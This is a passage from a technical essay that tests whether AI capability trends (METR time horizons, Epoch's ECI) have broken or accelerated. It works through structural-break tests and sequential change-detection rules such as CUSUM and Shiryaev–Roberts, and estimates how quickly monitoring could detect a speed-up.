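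METR's estimates of the doubling time moved the other way, from 196 days for 2019–2025 to 131 days since 2023. Growth in the full two-wave model can speed up for a while, because the factor 1 + γ₂r stays close to 1 until the gains from reasoning become large. The theorem leaves that factor out, so it cannot explain the speed-up.

### Checking the fitted ceiling

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint. The fitted midpoint falls between the releases of o3 and Grok 4. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for these models as 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, so the implied ceiling is roughly 3 hours to 3 hours 40 minutes. The table compares later estimates with the upper figure.

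| Model | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of a 3 h 40 min ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 3.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | at least 4.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week (40 h) | not reported | 11 |

METR published the first of these estimates in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. That estimate alone could not rule out the sigmoid, because its interval included the ceiling. The intervals that Cotra gives for Claude Opus 4.6 and The Decoder reports for Claude Mythos Preview both lie entirely above the ceiling. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information.

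These numbers are not strictly comparable, because METR changed its task suite twice and most of the human times in the latest one are estimates. But neither problem seems likely to explain an overshoot this large. When METR first enlarged the suite, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by only about a tenth, and a systematic error in human times would shift the ceiling and the later horizons together. A sigmoid with a midpoint in June 2025 is wrong, although one with a later midpoint remains possible.

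METR's long-run exponential was also too low. According to Cotra, a doubling time of just over six months implied a frontier horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Her own median forecast was 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of a horizon above about 40 hours. The two-wave model roughly matched METR's projection until July 2026 and then fell below it, so it missed by more. An exponential whose growth rate had increased once, as in Epoch AI's reasoning split, came closer than any of these.

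### When to expect a ceiling

No quantity can grow exponentially forever, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that this fact doesn't help predict when growth will slow. Its examples include official forecasts that solar installations would level off, repeated year after year while installations kept growing, and United Nations projections that declining birth rates were about to stabilise. It puts the University of Pennsylvania sigmoid at the top of the same list because the next model released was already far above the curve.

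The essay's preferred way to locate a ceiling is to understand the process behind the growth. An epidemiologist can forecast the end of an outbreak from the number of people still susceptible, and an engineer can calculate the top speed of a type of jet engine. Both use information from outside the growth curve, so they don't have to rely on fitting the part where a logistic and an exponential look the same.

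For someone who knows nothing about the process, Astral Codex Ten falls back on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted a years and the observer meets it at a random point in its life, then

P(it ends within s more years) = s/(a + s)

The essay dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so a = 7. The median remaining life is therefore seven years, and the chance that the era ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

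The answer depends heavily on which trend is meant. The faster trend, counted from the first reasoning model in September 2024, was two and a quarter years old in December 2026, and the same formula gives a 47% chance that it ends within two years. The formula also assumes that the trend is observed at a random moment, which is doubtful because people tend to analyse a trend just after a striking development. The formula is still useful against the claim that a ceiling is imminent merely because one must exist.

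*METR Time Horizons* bases its case for a slowdown on a causal argument rather than the shape of the curve. It estimates that time horizons are growing about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024, and attributes the difference to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending, developers can no longer expand it so quickly, so the essay predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027. That slowdown had not appeared in METR's data by November 2026, since the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports is still equivalent to 10 times a year.

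### Hyperbolic growth in METR's data

METR compared three curves on models from early 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Fitting the curves on different scales can reverse this result. On the data up to GPT-5, a hyperbola with q = 2 that minimises error in raw time has about one-sixth of the squared error of an exponential fitted to logarithms. When both curves minimise error in raw time, the hyperbola's error is about twice the exponential's. The exponential also fits better when both are fitted to logarithms.

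These comparisons stop in 2025, however, and Epoch AI's accelerating curves did well on data that run into 2026. If growth is hyperbolic, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, which later data could check. Economists use formal tests for this kind of divergence to look for bubbles in asset prices. METR's doubling-time estimate fell by about 21 days, from 131 in January 2026 to about 110 in November, but the earlier change of task suite had lowered it by 34 days with largely the same models.

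Measuring ability in hours may also have distorted part of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length in the range up to 30 minutes. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so the frontier crossed this range after its release in March 2023. Steady improvement in the underlying ability would then have made the horizon grow unusually fast until it passed 30 minutes, and more slowly afterward. An analyst could mistake the fast growth for hyperbolic growth if the data ended partway through the range, or the slowdown for the start of a ceiling if the data ended soon after it.

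## Testing past data for a break in the trend

Tests for a structural break check whether a straight trend changed its slope or level at some date, which is a simpler hypothesis than hyperbolic growth. A reader can work through them by hand using the scores behind Epoch AI's finding that the rate of progress on the ECI nearly doubled in April 2024. Epoch AI analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and 17 of them set a record.

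| Release | Model | ECI | Residual, one line | Residual, two joined lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Dec 2021 | Gopher | 104.0 | −3.9 | −5.9 |
| 13 Dec 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| 28 Jan 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 110.0 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| 15 Mar 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | −5.6 | −1.9 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | −6.1 | −2.2 |
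| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.3 | −6.0 | −2.5 |
| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | −2.4 | 1.0 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 9 Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.0 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 146.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 148.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.7 | −2.2 |
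| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 3.1 | −0.3 |

The single line rises by 10.9 points a year. The joined lines rise by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards.

### When the date is known in advance

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. It compares one line through all the data with two separate lines, split at a date that the analyst chose without looking at the data:

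F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/q] / [RSS₂/(n − k)]

RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums of squared residuals from fitting one line and two lines, q is the number of extra parameters in the two-line fit, and k is its total number of parameters. F is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, divided by the remaining noise.

Splitting the 17 models at 8 April 2024 gives RSS₁ = 236.9 and RSS₂ = 134.9. With q = 2 and k = 4, F is 4.9 and the p-value is 0.03. If the two lines have to meet at the break, only the slope can change, so q = 1 and k = 3. RSS₂ rises slightly to 138.2, F is 10.0 and the p-value is 0.007. The second version gives a smaller p-value because the separate lines hardly differ in level at the break, so the extra parameter barely reduces RSS₂.

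Chow's formula uses a single noise estimate for both sides of the break, but the typical residual from the separate lines is 5.2 points before April 2024 and 1.7 points after. The slopes are 9.0 points a year before the break and 15.9 after, and estimating the noise separately for each side gives them standard errors of 2.6 and 0.9. The p-value for the difference in slopes is then about 0.05.

### When the date comes from a search

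Nobody picked 8 April 2024 in advance. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Repeating the joined-line test at a few other dates gives this profile:

| Date of break | F |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | 1.3 |
| 8 September 2023 | 5.0 |
| 29 February 2024 | 9.5 |
| 8 April 2024 | 10.0 |
| 12 September 2024 | 6.9 |
| 17 December 2024 | 4.3 |

If the trend never changed, testing a single date fixed in advance would give an F above 4.6 only 5% of the time. But the largest F over many dates exceeds 4.6 much more often, because every date is another chance for noise to look like a bend. Neighbouring dates give similar values of F, so tests at 5,000 dates aren't 5,000 independent tests, and multiplying the p-value by 5,000 would be far too strict.

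Donald Andrews worked out the correct thresholds for long series in 1993. When the test covers one coefficient and searches the middle 70% of the record, the 5% threshold rises from 3.8 to nearly 9. These thresholds apply to regressions without a time trend. For the 17 models, a geometric bound that Harold Hotelling derived in 1939 can replace them, giving a threshold of about 9.3 if the search leaves out the first and last tenth of the releases. The observed value of 10.0 exceeds this threshold, with a p-value of about 0.04 instead of 0.007.

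Searches for a break leave out the start and end of the data because a line through only one or two models can fit almost any data. As a result, the test cannot find a break in the most recent releases.

Epoch AI estimated its uncertainty by bootstrapping the models, rebuilding the frontier series and refitting the lines for each sample. Its 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope, 13 to 18 for the later one, and 1.3 to 3.1 for their ratio. The interval for the date of the break runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The evidence that the pace rose is therefore stronger than the evidence for when it rose or by how much.

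### More than one break

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method first calculates the sum of squared residuals for every possible segment of the record. A record of 17 observations has 153 segments. The method then finds the best single break for each opening stretch of the data, uses those results to find the best pair, and so on. This finds the best combination without trying them all. To decide how many breaks to keep, the analyst tests each segment for one more break and stops when no result exceeds the threshold. The threshold rises at each step because there are more segments to search.

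Segmented regression fits lines that join at the breaks, and analysts often choose the number of breaks by BIC. Epoch AI reports a BIC of 50.4 for one line and 47.0 for two, equivalent to a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the break. This calculation counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, although searching over dates can improve the fit by more than one such parameter would. Counting it as two would shrink the BIC gap to 0.7, leaving the two models nearly tied.

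Adding a second break in June 2022 cuts the sum of squared residuals from 138 to 48 and the BIC to about 35. The slopes become 39 points a year until June 2022, 1.4 until April 2024, and 16 after that. Putting the first break at the release of GPT-3.5 instead fits almost as well and gives a middle slope of about 5.

The evidence for the early burst comes from four models released within 14 weeks. Their 90% intervals are 18 to 33 points wide, so the burst may be measurement error. Whether or not it is real, dividing the earlier years differently barely changes the estimate of the faster pace since April 2024, but it does change the estimate of the pace before then. The earlier pace of 8 points a year is an average of a steep rise and a near standstill, which also makes the ratio of 1.9 less reliable.

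### Noise that fades and noise that accumulates

All these p-values also require independent errors. That is reasonable for measurement error, since a lucky score for one model does nothing for the next. A better training method is different. Later models inherit it, so the whole series shifts up and stays there. If progress consists of such shocks around an average pace, the series is a random walk with drift:

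yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + b + εₜ

The best estimate of the drift b is the average change. When the changes are added up, every intermediate value cancels, leaving

b̂ = (y_T − y₀)/T, with standard error σ/√T

where T is the elapsed time and σ is the typical size of the shocks over one unit of time. Only the first and last readings matter. Measuring more models in between doesn't help, and a record twice as long cuts the standard error by a factor of only 1.4. With independent errors around a line and a steady flow of releases, doubling the record cuts it by a factor of 2.8.

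The result can depend on whether the test assumes independent errors or shocks that accumulate. The best ECI score at the end of each quarter from December 2021 to December 2025 gives 17 readings. With independent errors, joined lines that bend at the end of March 2024 give F = 17.7 and a p-value of about 0.001. If the shocks accumulate, the test compares the average quarterly change before and after that date. The averages correspond to 7.8 and 15.7 points a year, almost the same acceleration as the joined lines show, but the difference of 7.9 has a standard error of 6.5, so F falls to 1.5 and the p-value rises to 0.25. Leaving out the first quarter, in which GPT-3.5 added 9.6 points, raises F to 5.2, well short of the threshold that applies when the break date is chosen by searching the data.

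The kind of noise is hard to identify from the data because an unmodelled bend leaves long runs of residuals with the same sign, which look like accumulated shocks. In the quarterly series, the correlation between neighbouring residuals is 0.50 around a single line and −0.16 around the joined lines.

Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu designed a test in 2009 for analysts who do not know which case they are in. It has four steps:

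1. Fit the trend with a break, and estimate how strongly each residual depends on the one before. Call this coefficient α, and correct it for the bias that short samples cause.
2. If α is within 1/√n of 1, set it to exactly 1.
3. Replace each reading yₜ with yₜ − αyₜ₋₁, and transform the trend terms in the same way. With α = 0 this leaves the original readings, and with α = 1 it leaves the changes.
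4. Test the break on the transformed data.

The second step makes the test work in both cases. Without it, an estimate slightly below 1 would give the wrong thresholds for a true random walk. When the break date is unknown, Perron and Yabu combine the statistics from all candidate dates into a weighted average that favours the largest. The thresholds are then nearly the same for both kinds of noise.

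With 17 readings, the second step applies to any α above 0.76. The estimate of −0.16 is far below that even after a plausible correction, so the method would treat the errors as nearly independent and find a significant break. This is weaker support than it seems, because fitting a line with a bend to a random walk of only 17 readings also removes most of the correlation between residuals, and Perron and Yabu's guarantees hold for long series.

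### The break in time horizons

METR's data point the same way. In METR's founding paper, Kwa and colleagues (2025) reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and added that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". Epoch AI later applied its joined-line method to the logarithm of the time horizon and found growth 40% faster from October 2024. METR's revision of January 2026 gives these doubling times, with 95% intervals where it calculated them:

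| Models included | First task suite | Enlarged task suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using first-suite results for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter in both columns, so the change of task suite did not create the acceleration. It did affect the size of the acceleration, because the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper.

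These figures do not test for a break. The longer periods contain the shorter ones, so comparing them understates any change. The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not for the chance that a few models happened to land above or below the trend. Choosing to start a trend in 2023 or 2024 after seeing the plot is also an informal search over dates.

The uneven task difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found cannot explain the break in time horizons, because it would have slowed growth once the frontier passed 30 minutes. In METR's first suite, the frontier reached 30 minutes in October 2024 with an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and growth then sped up. The horizon doubled 2.5 times in the 19 months between GPT-4 and that model, then 3.3 times in the next 13 months.

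Doubling times barely changed in ErnestScribbler's independent reanalysis, but it did not test for one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, the human completion times for those tasks are too short. Recent horizons would then be too low, and growth would have been faster than METR's trend shows.

### A jump that looks like a new slope

A trend fitted as two joined lines cannot represent a jump. If reasoning models raised scores once and progress then continued at its old pace, the fit would show a steeper slope instead, starting before the jump because the second line can only reach the higher scores gradually.

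A single jump is a serious rival to a change of slope as an explanation for the 17 record-setters. A constant pace of 8.8 points a year with a jump of 7.3 points at o1 has a BIC of 48.0, against 47.0 for the change of slope. Even if the data followed the jump model exactly, with no noise, fitting two joined lines with a bend in April 2024 would show an acceleration from 8.9 to 14.5 points a year. On data up to November 2025, the two explanations were nearly tied.

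Scores from later AI models distinguish the jump from the change of slope. Extended to June 2026, the fit with a jump predicts a record of 157, and the fit with a change of slope predicts 163. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month in Epoch AI's updated data. The 13 record-setting reasoning models released by then follow a slope of 14.2 points a year, with a 95% interval from 12.8 to 15.6 if their errors are independent. If shocks accumulate, quarterly readings since December 2024 give a slope of 13.2 points a year, with an interval from 8.5 to 17.9, which barely includes the pace of 8.8.

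Reasoning models also cannot explain the whole change, because progress among non-reasoning models had sped up before the first reasoning models appeared. In the same data, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and by 11 points in the year between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5. o1 came out during the second year, but the score had already gained 3.5 points between February and June 2024. Epoch AI's trend line of 6 points a year averages the slow year and the fast one. This earlier speed-up helps explain why the search placed the break in April 2024, five months before o1-mini.

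There was probably a jump as well as a change of slope, as Epoch AI concluded in its eight-curve study. A model with only a jump has predicted incorrectly, but it is still uncertain how much of the rise in 2024 came from the jump and how much from the change of slope.

### The readings of late 2026

The newest ECI record is above the faster trend. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to scores as they stood on 1 September 2026, predicts 168 for 9 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.4 to 173.9. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day, and it scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is six points above the line, or about five months of progress at the reasoning models' pace.

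Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Epoch AI had just switched the index to a Bayesian method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. Bogaart and colleagues put the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, at 169, whereas Lee had put it at 166. A similar increase for Claude Fable 5.2 would account for half its distance from the line, whether the rise came from the new method or from additional benchmark results. A test for a second break would need the whole series on the new scoring and more models after the supposed break. GPT-6.2 Astra is one candidate, since *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places it with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

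METR's data show no second break either. In November, Faisal reported a doubling time of about 110 days, which is within January's interval of 107 to 161 days.

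## Detection delay and false alarms when data arrive one model at a time

Break tests on past data are designed to be run once, on a complete record. An analyst who wants to notice an acceleration soon after it starts will instead repeat the test whenever a company releases a new model. Repeated testing, like searching over break dates, raises the risk of a false alarm above the 5% allowed for a single test.

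Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated how often repeated tests would find a difference between two equally good treatments. The last column gives the stricter significance level that each test needs to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm, each test at 5% | Level needed for 5% overall |
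|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Twenty independent tests would give a 64% chance of a false alarm. The chance here is lower because each test reuses the data from the one before, but it still rises to 37% after 100 tests. With unlimited data it reaches 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes for companies that keep checking online experiments until a result becomes significant.

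The stricter significance levels work only if the analyst fixes the number of tests in advance, but monitoring of AI progress, unlike a trial, has no planned end. Rules for open-ended monitoring therefore control the average run length, which is the mean number of observations before a false alarm. These rules make false alarms rare, though one will eventually occur.

### The CUSUM rule

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published the best-known rule of this kind in 1954 for quality control. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running score:

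Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)]), with S₀ = 0

Here xₙ is the newest observation, f₀ is its probability density if nothing has changed, and f₁ is its density after the change. The logarithm is positive when xₙ fits the changed trend better than the old one, and negative when it fits worse. The rule raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold b. It resets negative totals to zero because a long period without change could otherwise build up a large negative total, which would delay the alarm after a real change.

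If errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the change raises scores by δ, each new model adds (δ/σ²)(r − δ/2) to the running sum, where r is the model's distance above the old trend line. When σ is 2 ECI points and δ is 4, this simplifies to r − 2. An alarm threshold of ln 100, or about 4.6, guarantees an average of at least 100 models before a false alarm.

For example, six of the 17 record-setters from the break tests came out before April 2024, and a line through those six rises by 9.0 points a year. The table shows the results of applying the rule to the models that followed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 31 March 2025 as in Epoch AI's later data. The table's last column is for a second rule, described below.

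| Release | Model | Points above old line | Added to score | CUSUM score | Shiryaev–Roberts score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | −3.6 | −5.6 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | −3.4 | −5.4 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.3 | −1.7 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 44 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 448 |

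The score passes 4.6 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost a year after the break date that Epoch AI estimated in hindsight. Nobody could have run this exact calculation at the time, because the index dates from 2025. The alarm is also weaker than it looks, because the rule treats the old line as exact when it is estimated imprecisely from six scattered models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 4 points above the line's extrapolated value for the end of March 2025, and that value has a standard error of about 7 points.

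### The Shiryaev–Roberts rule

CUSUM's score is the strongest case for a change at any single starting date. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the evidence for all possible starting dates instead. Albert Shiryaev introduced it in 1961 and S. W. Roberts studied it in 1966, according to *On optimality of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure for detecting a change in distribution* (2009). In the notation of Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, the recursion is

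Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁)Λₙ, with R₀ = 0

where Λₙ is the likelihood ratio f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ), and the alarm comes when R reaches a threshold A. With A = 100, the example gives an alarm on the same model as CUSUM.

The guarantee on false alarms holds because Λ averages 1 if nothing has changed, so the expected value of R rises by 1 with each observation. The average value of R at the alarm therefore equals the average number of observations up to the alarm. R is at least A at the alarm, so the average run length is also at least A. Before an alarm, e^S never exceeds the larger of R and 1, so CUSUM with b = ln A cannot raise an alarm earlier, and the same guarantee holds. The true run length is usually longer than A, and is roughly 500 models for the CUSUM in the example.

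A rule with an average run length of 100 models can still raise a false alarm much sooner. At six record-setting models a year, 100 models take nearly 17 years to arrive, but if the risk is the same at each release, the chance of a false alarm is about 6% in the first year and 16% in the first three. An analyst who cares about a fixed period can use the versions of both rules in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025), which directly limit the probability of a false alarm over that period.

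### How fast any rule can be

Gary Lorden set out the trade-off between delay and false alarms in 1971. Among all rules with an average run length of at least A, Lorden looked for the one with the smallest worst-case average delay. The worst case covers every possible date of the change and every possible run of data before it. For long run lengths, the smallest achievable delay is approximately

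ln A / I

observations, where I is the average amount that one observation adds to the log-likelihood ratio after the change. Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches this bound as A grows, a result that *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes as the first of its kind. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, for any finite run length and not only in the limit.

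The bound on detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length. For a jump of 4 points with σ = 2, I is δ²/(2σ²) = 2, so the bound is 2.3 models for an average run length of 100 and 3.5 models for 1,000. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about one model to the bound.

Lorden's criterion is pessimistic because it assumes the most misleading history before the change. In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed a milder criterion that averages over histories and takes the worst case only over the date of the change. No rule is best for every date. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) reports that Pollak and David Siegmund, studying a continuous-time version of the problem, found CUSUM faster for changes near the start of monitoring and Shiryaev–Roberts faster for changes long afterwards.

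Most results for Pollak's criterion hold only as the run length goes to infinity, so they poorly describe a record with six observations a year. Tajer solved the problem for finite run lengths in September 2026. The near-optimal rules have the Shiryaev–Roberts form, but both the alarm threshold and the 1 in the recursion can change over time. In one example with yes-or-no observations, the optimal rule beats every Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a constant threshold. All these results assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change.

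### When the size of the change is unknown

An analyst watching for an acceleration doesn't know in advance how large it will be. One option is to set δ to the smallest change worth detecting. The other is the generalized likelihood ratio, which uses the best-fitting size for each possible starting date and keeps the highest score. For a jump that has affected the last n models, that score is

(r₁ + … + rₙ)² / (2nσ²)

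After Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best fit is a jump of 4.75 points beginning with o1, with a score of 9.5²/16, or 5.6, compared with 5.5 for the fixed size of 4 points. A fitted size never scores lower than a fixed one, so the generalized rule needs a higher threshold to keep the same average run length.

An acceleration changes the slope, so its effect grows with time. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, developed both kinds of rule for slope changes, with failing aircraft engines as one application. Their generalized rule multiplies each residual by the time since the supposed change, so the latest observations count most. They also found that a rule designed for jumps detects a slope change almost as quickly but estimates badly when the change began.

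### The delay for a change of slope

Suppose the slope of the frontier trend rises by Δ points a year. After t years the new trend is Δt points above the old one, and a model released then adds (Δt)²/(2σ²) to the log-likelihood ratio on average. With m models a year, the expected total after T years is

∫₀ᵀ m(Δt)²/(2σ²) dt = mΔ²T³/(6σ²)

An alarm becomes likely when this total reaches ln A. Solving for T gives

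T ≈ (6σ² ln A / (mΔ²))^(1/3)

Cao and colleagues derive the same cube root with time counted in observations, and prove that no rule can do better to first order when A is large.

For example, if m = 6, σ = 2 ECI points, Δ = 7 points a year and A = 100, then T³ is 0.376 and T is 0.72 years, or between eight and nine months, assuming the analyst knows the old trend exactly. With a release every two months, the expected total evidence is 0.2 after the first model, 0.9 after the second, 2.4 after the third and 5.1 after the fourth, so more than half of it comes from the fourth model.

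Individual delays vary around this figure. A CUSUM set to the true slope has at least a 15% chance of raising an alarm within six months, 56% within eight and 86% within ten. The next table shows results when one input changes at a time.

| Input changed | Delay in months |
|---|---|
| None (m = 6, σ = 2, Δ = 7, A = 100) | 8.7 |
| 3 models a year | 10.9 |
| 12 models a year | 6.9 |
| Noise of 1 point | 5.5 |
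| Noise of 4 points | 13.7 |
| Slope rises by 3.5 points a year | 13.7 |
| Slope rises by 14 points a year | 5.5 |
| Average run length of 20 models | 7.5 |
| Average run length of 1,000 models | 9.9 |
| Average run length of 5,000 models | 10.6 |

Halving the noise in each model's measurement shortens the detection delay by more than a third, while doubling the number of models shortens it by a fifth. Requiring fewer false alarms adds little to the delay. Cao and colleagues describe run lengths of 5,000 and 10,000 observations as usual in practice. At six models a year, 5,000 observations would take more than 800 years, yet the stricter threshold adds only two months to the delay.

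On the current trend of 14 ECI points a year, Δ = 7 is a 50% speed-up. Some proposed warning thresholds are higher. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes one from Anthropic, which is double the rate of progress expected without significant AI contributions to AI research. It also uses a threshold of five times the trend for at least three months. A doubling gives Δ = 14 and a detection delay of five and a half months. Five times the trend gives Δ = 56 and a delay of about two months, so a single new model could be enough to detect the change. Neither calculation would show that AI had caused the change, and Anthropic's threshold also requires that to be plausible.

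Detection delays can be much shorter when observations are frequent. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) applied a slope-change rule to daily case counts from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. The rule detected an increase on 26 February 2020 and estimated that the increase had begun about five days earlier. Those five days provided five observations, which would take about ten months to collect at the AI frontier.

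### When the old trend is also uncertain

The formula's assumption of an exactly known old trend is generous. Suppose the analyst has to estimate it from L years of earlier data with the same noise and frequency of releases. An error in the old slope then looks partly like a change, and the expected evidence shrinks by a factor of (L/(L + T))³. If T₀ is the delay with a known trend, the delay becomes

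T = T₀L/(L − T₀)

When T₀ is 8.7 months, the detection delay is 11.4 months with three years of earlier data, 13.5 months with two years and 31 months with one year. If the earlier record is shorter than T₀, the expected evidence never reaches the threshold. By December 2026, the faster trend for reasoning models had lasted about two and a quarter years. A 50% speed-up starting that month would take about 13 months to detect, and somewhat longer with the higher threshold needed when parameters are estimated.

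*Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) found the same pattern in simulated streams of normally distributed data. When the rule had to estimate the original distribution from the stream, it detected a change faster if the change came after 100 observations than if it came after 25.

If shocks accumulate instead of fading, the evidence grows in proportion to T and not T³. The delay becomes

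T ≈ 2s² ln A/Δ²

where s is the typical size of a year's shocks. Quarterly ECI records from December 2024 to June 2026 imply an s of about 2.3 points. With Δ = 7 and A = 100 the delay is about a year, again with the old trend known exactly. An acceleration half as large takes four times as long to detect. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) offers an online test for correlated errors and an unknown starting level, though it looks for a change of level rather than slope.

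### The ECI simulations

Ho and colleagues tested a simpler rule when they introduced the method behind the ECI. They simulated, for example, 600 models spread over 2020 to 2030, about 60 a year. Capability rose linearly until a chosen date, then faster. They scored each model on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%.

The rule searches for the best break date, as the tests on past data do, and relies mainly on frontier models. It reports an acceleration if the slope ratio, the later slope divided by the earlier one, exceeds a set value. With moderate noise and all models speeding up together, the rule detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

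The delay formula gives a similar answer. With 60 models a year, noise of 0.05 capability units, a slope that doubles from 0.35 units a year, and A = 100, the expected delay is 2.5 months. The agreement is partly luck, because the simulated rule was not designed for that run length and relied mainly on frontier models.

The number of models explains much of the gap between this figure and the earlier example's eight to nine months. With six models a year instead of 60, the formula gives a delay of 5.5 months instead of 2.5. Given the anchors in *Frontier Lag* (2026), the simulation's noise of 0.05 units equals 1.2 to 1.5 points on the published ECI, only a little below the example's 2 points.

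When Ho and colleagues raised the noise eightfold, from half to four times the baseline, the delay grew by a factor of 4.1 on average. This is close to the formula's prediction of 8^(2/3), or 4.

In the simulations, the size of the acceleration affected the detection delay much less than it should have. A fourfold acceleration adds three times as much slope as a twofold one, which should halve the delay, and an eightfold acceleration should cut the twofold delay by almost three-quarters. But a fourfold acceleration was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one. Ho and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

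The slope-ratio threshold probably accounts for much of it. A month after the break there are only about five new models, and the estimate of the new slope has a standard error of nearly 0.5 units a year. That is more than the 0.35 units that a doubling adds, so noise alone can push the ratio over the threshold and make detection of small accelerations faster. CUSUM signals only after a fixed amount of evidence has accumulated, but a ratio can be high when there is little evidence. Detection of large accelerations is slower because the rule needs enough models to locate a break and then fit a line after it. For an eightfold acceleration, the formula's delay is about three weeks, and the three to four models released in that time are too few.

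In simulations without any acceleration, the rule reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if the rule never missed a real doubling, a 38% false-positive rate would limit the Bayes factor of an alarm to 1/0.38, or 2.6. An alarm would then raise a 10% prior probability of a doubling to only 23%.

Epoch AI's summary describes detection within two to three months as reliable and omits the false-positive rate. Ho and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they call their method ad hoc, recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further, and suggest sequential tests as a likely improvement. They have not published results from CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts on the same simulated data, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

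### From finished model to published score

All these delays start at the change in the trend and assume that a model's score is available on its release date. In practice, developers finish a model some time before they release it, and evaluators need more time to test it. If internal testing takes three months and benchmark scores take another month, the delay in the main example grows from 8.7 months to 12.7.

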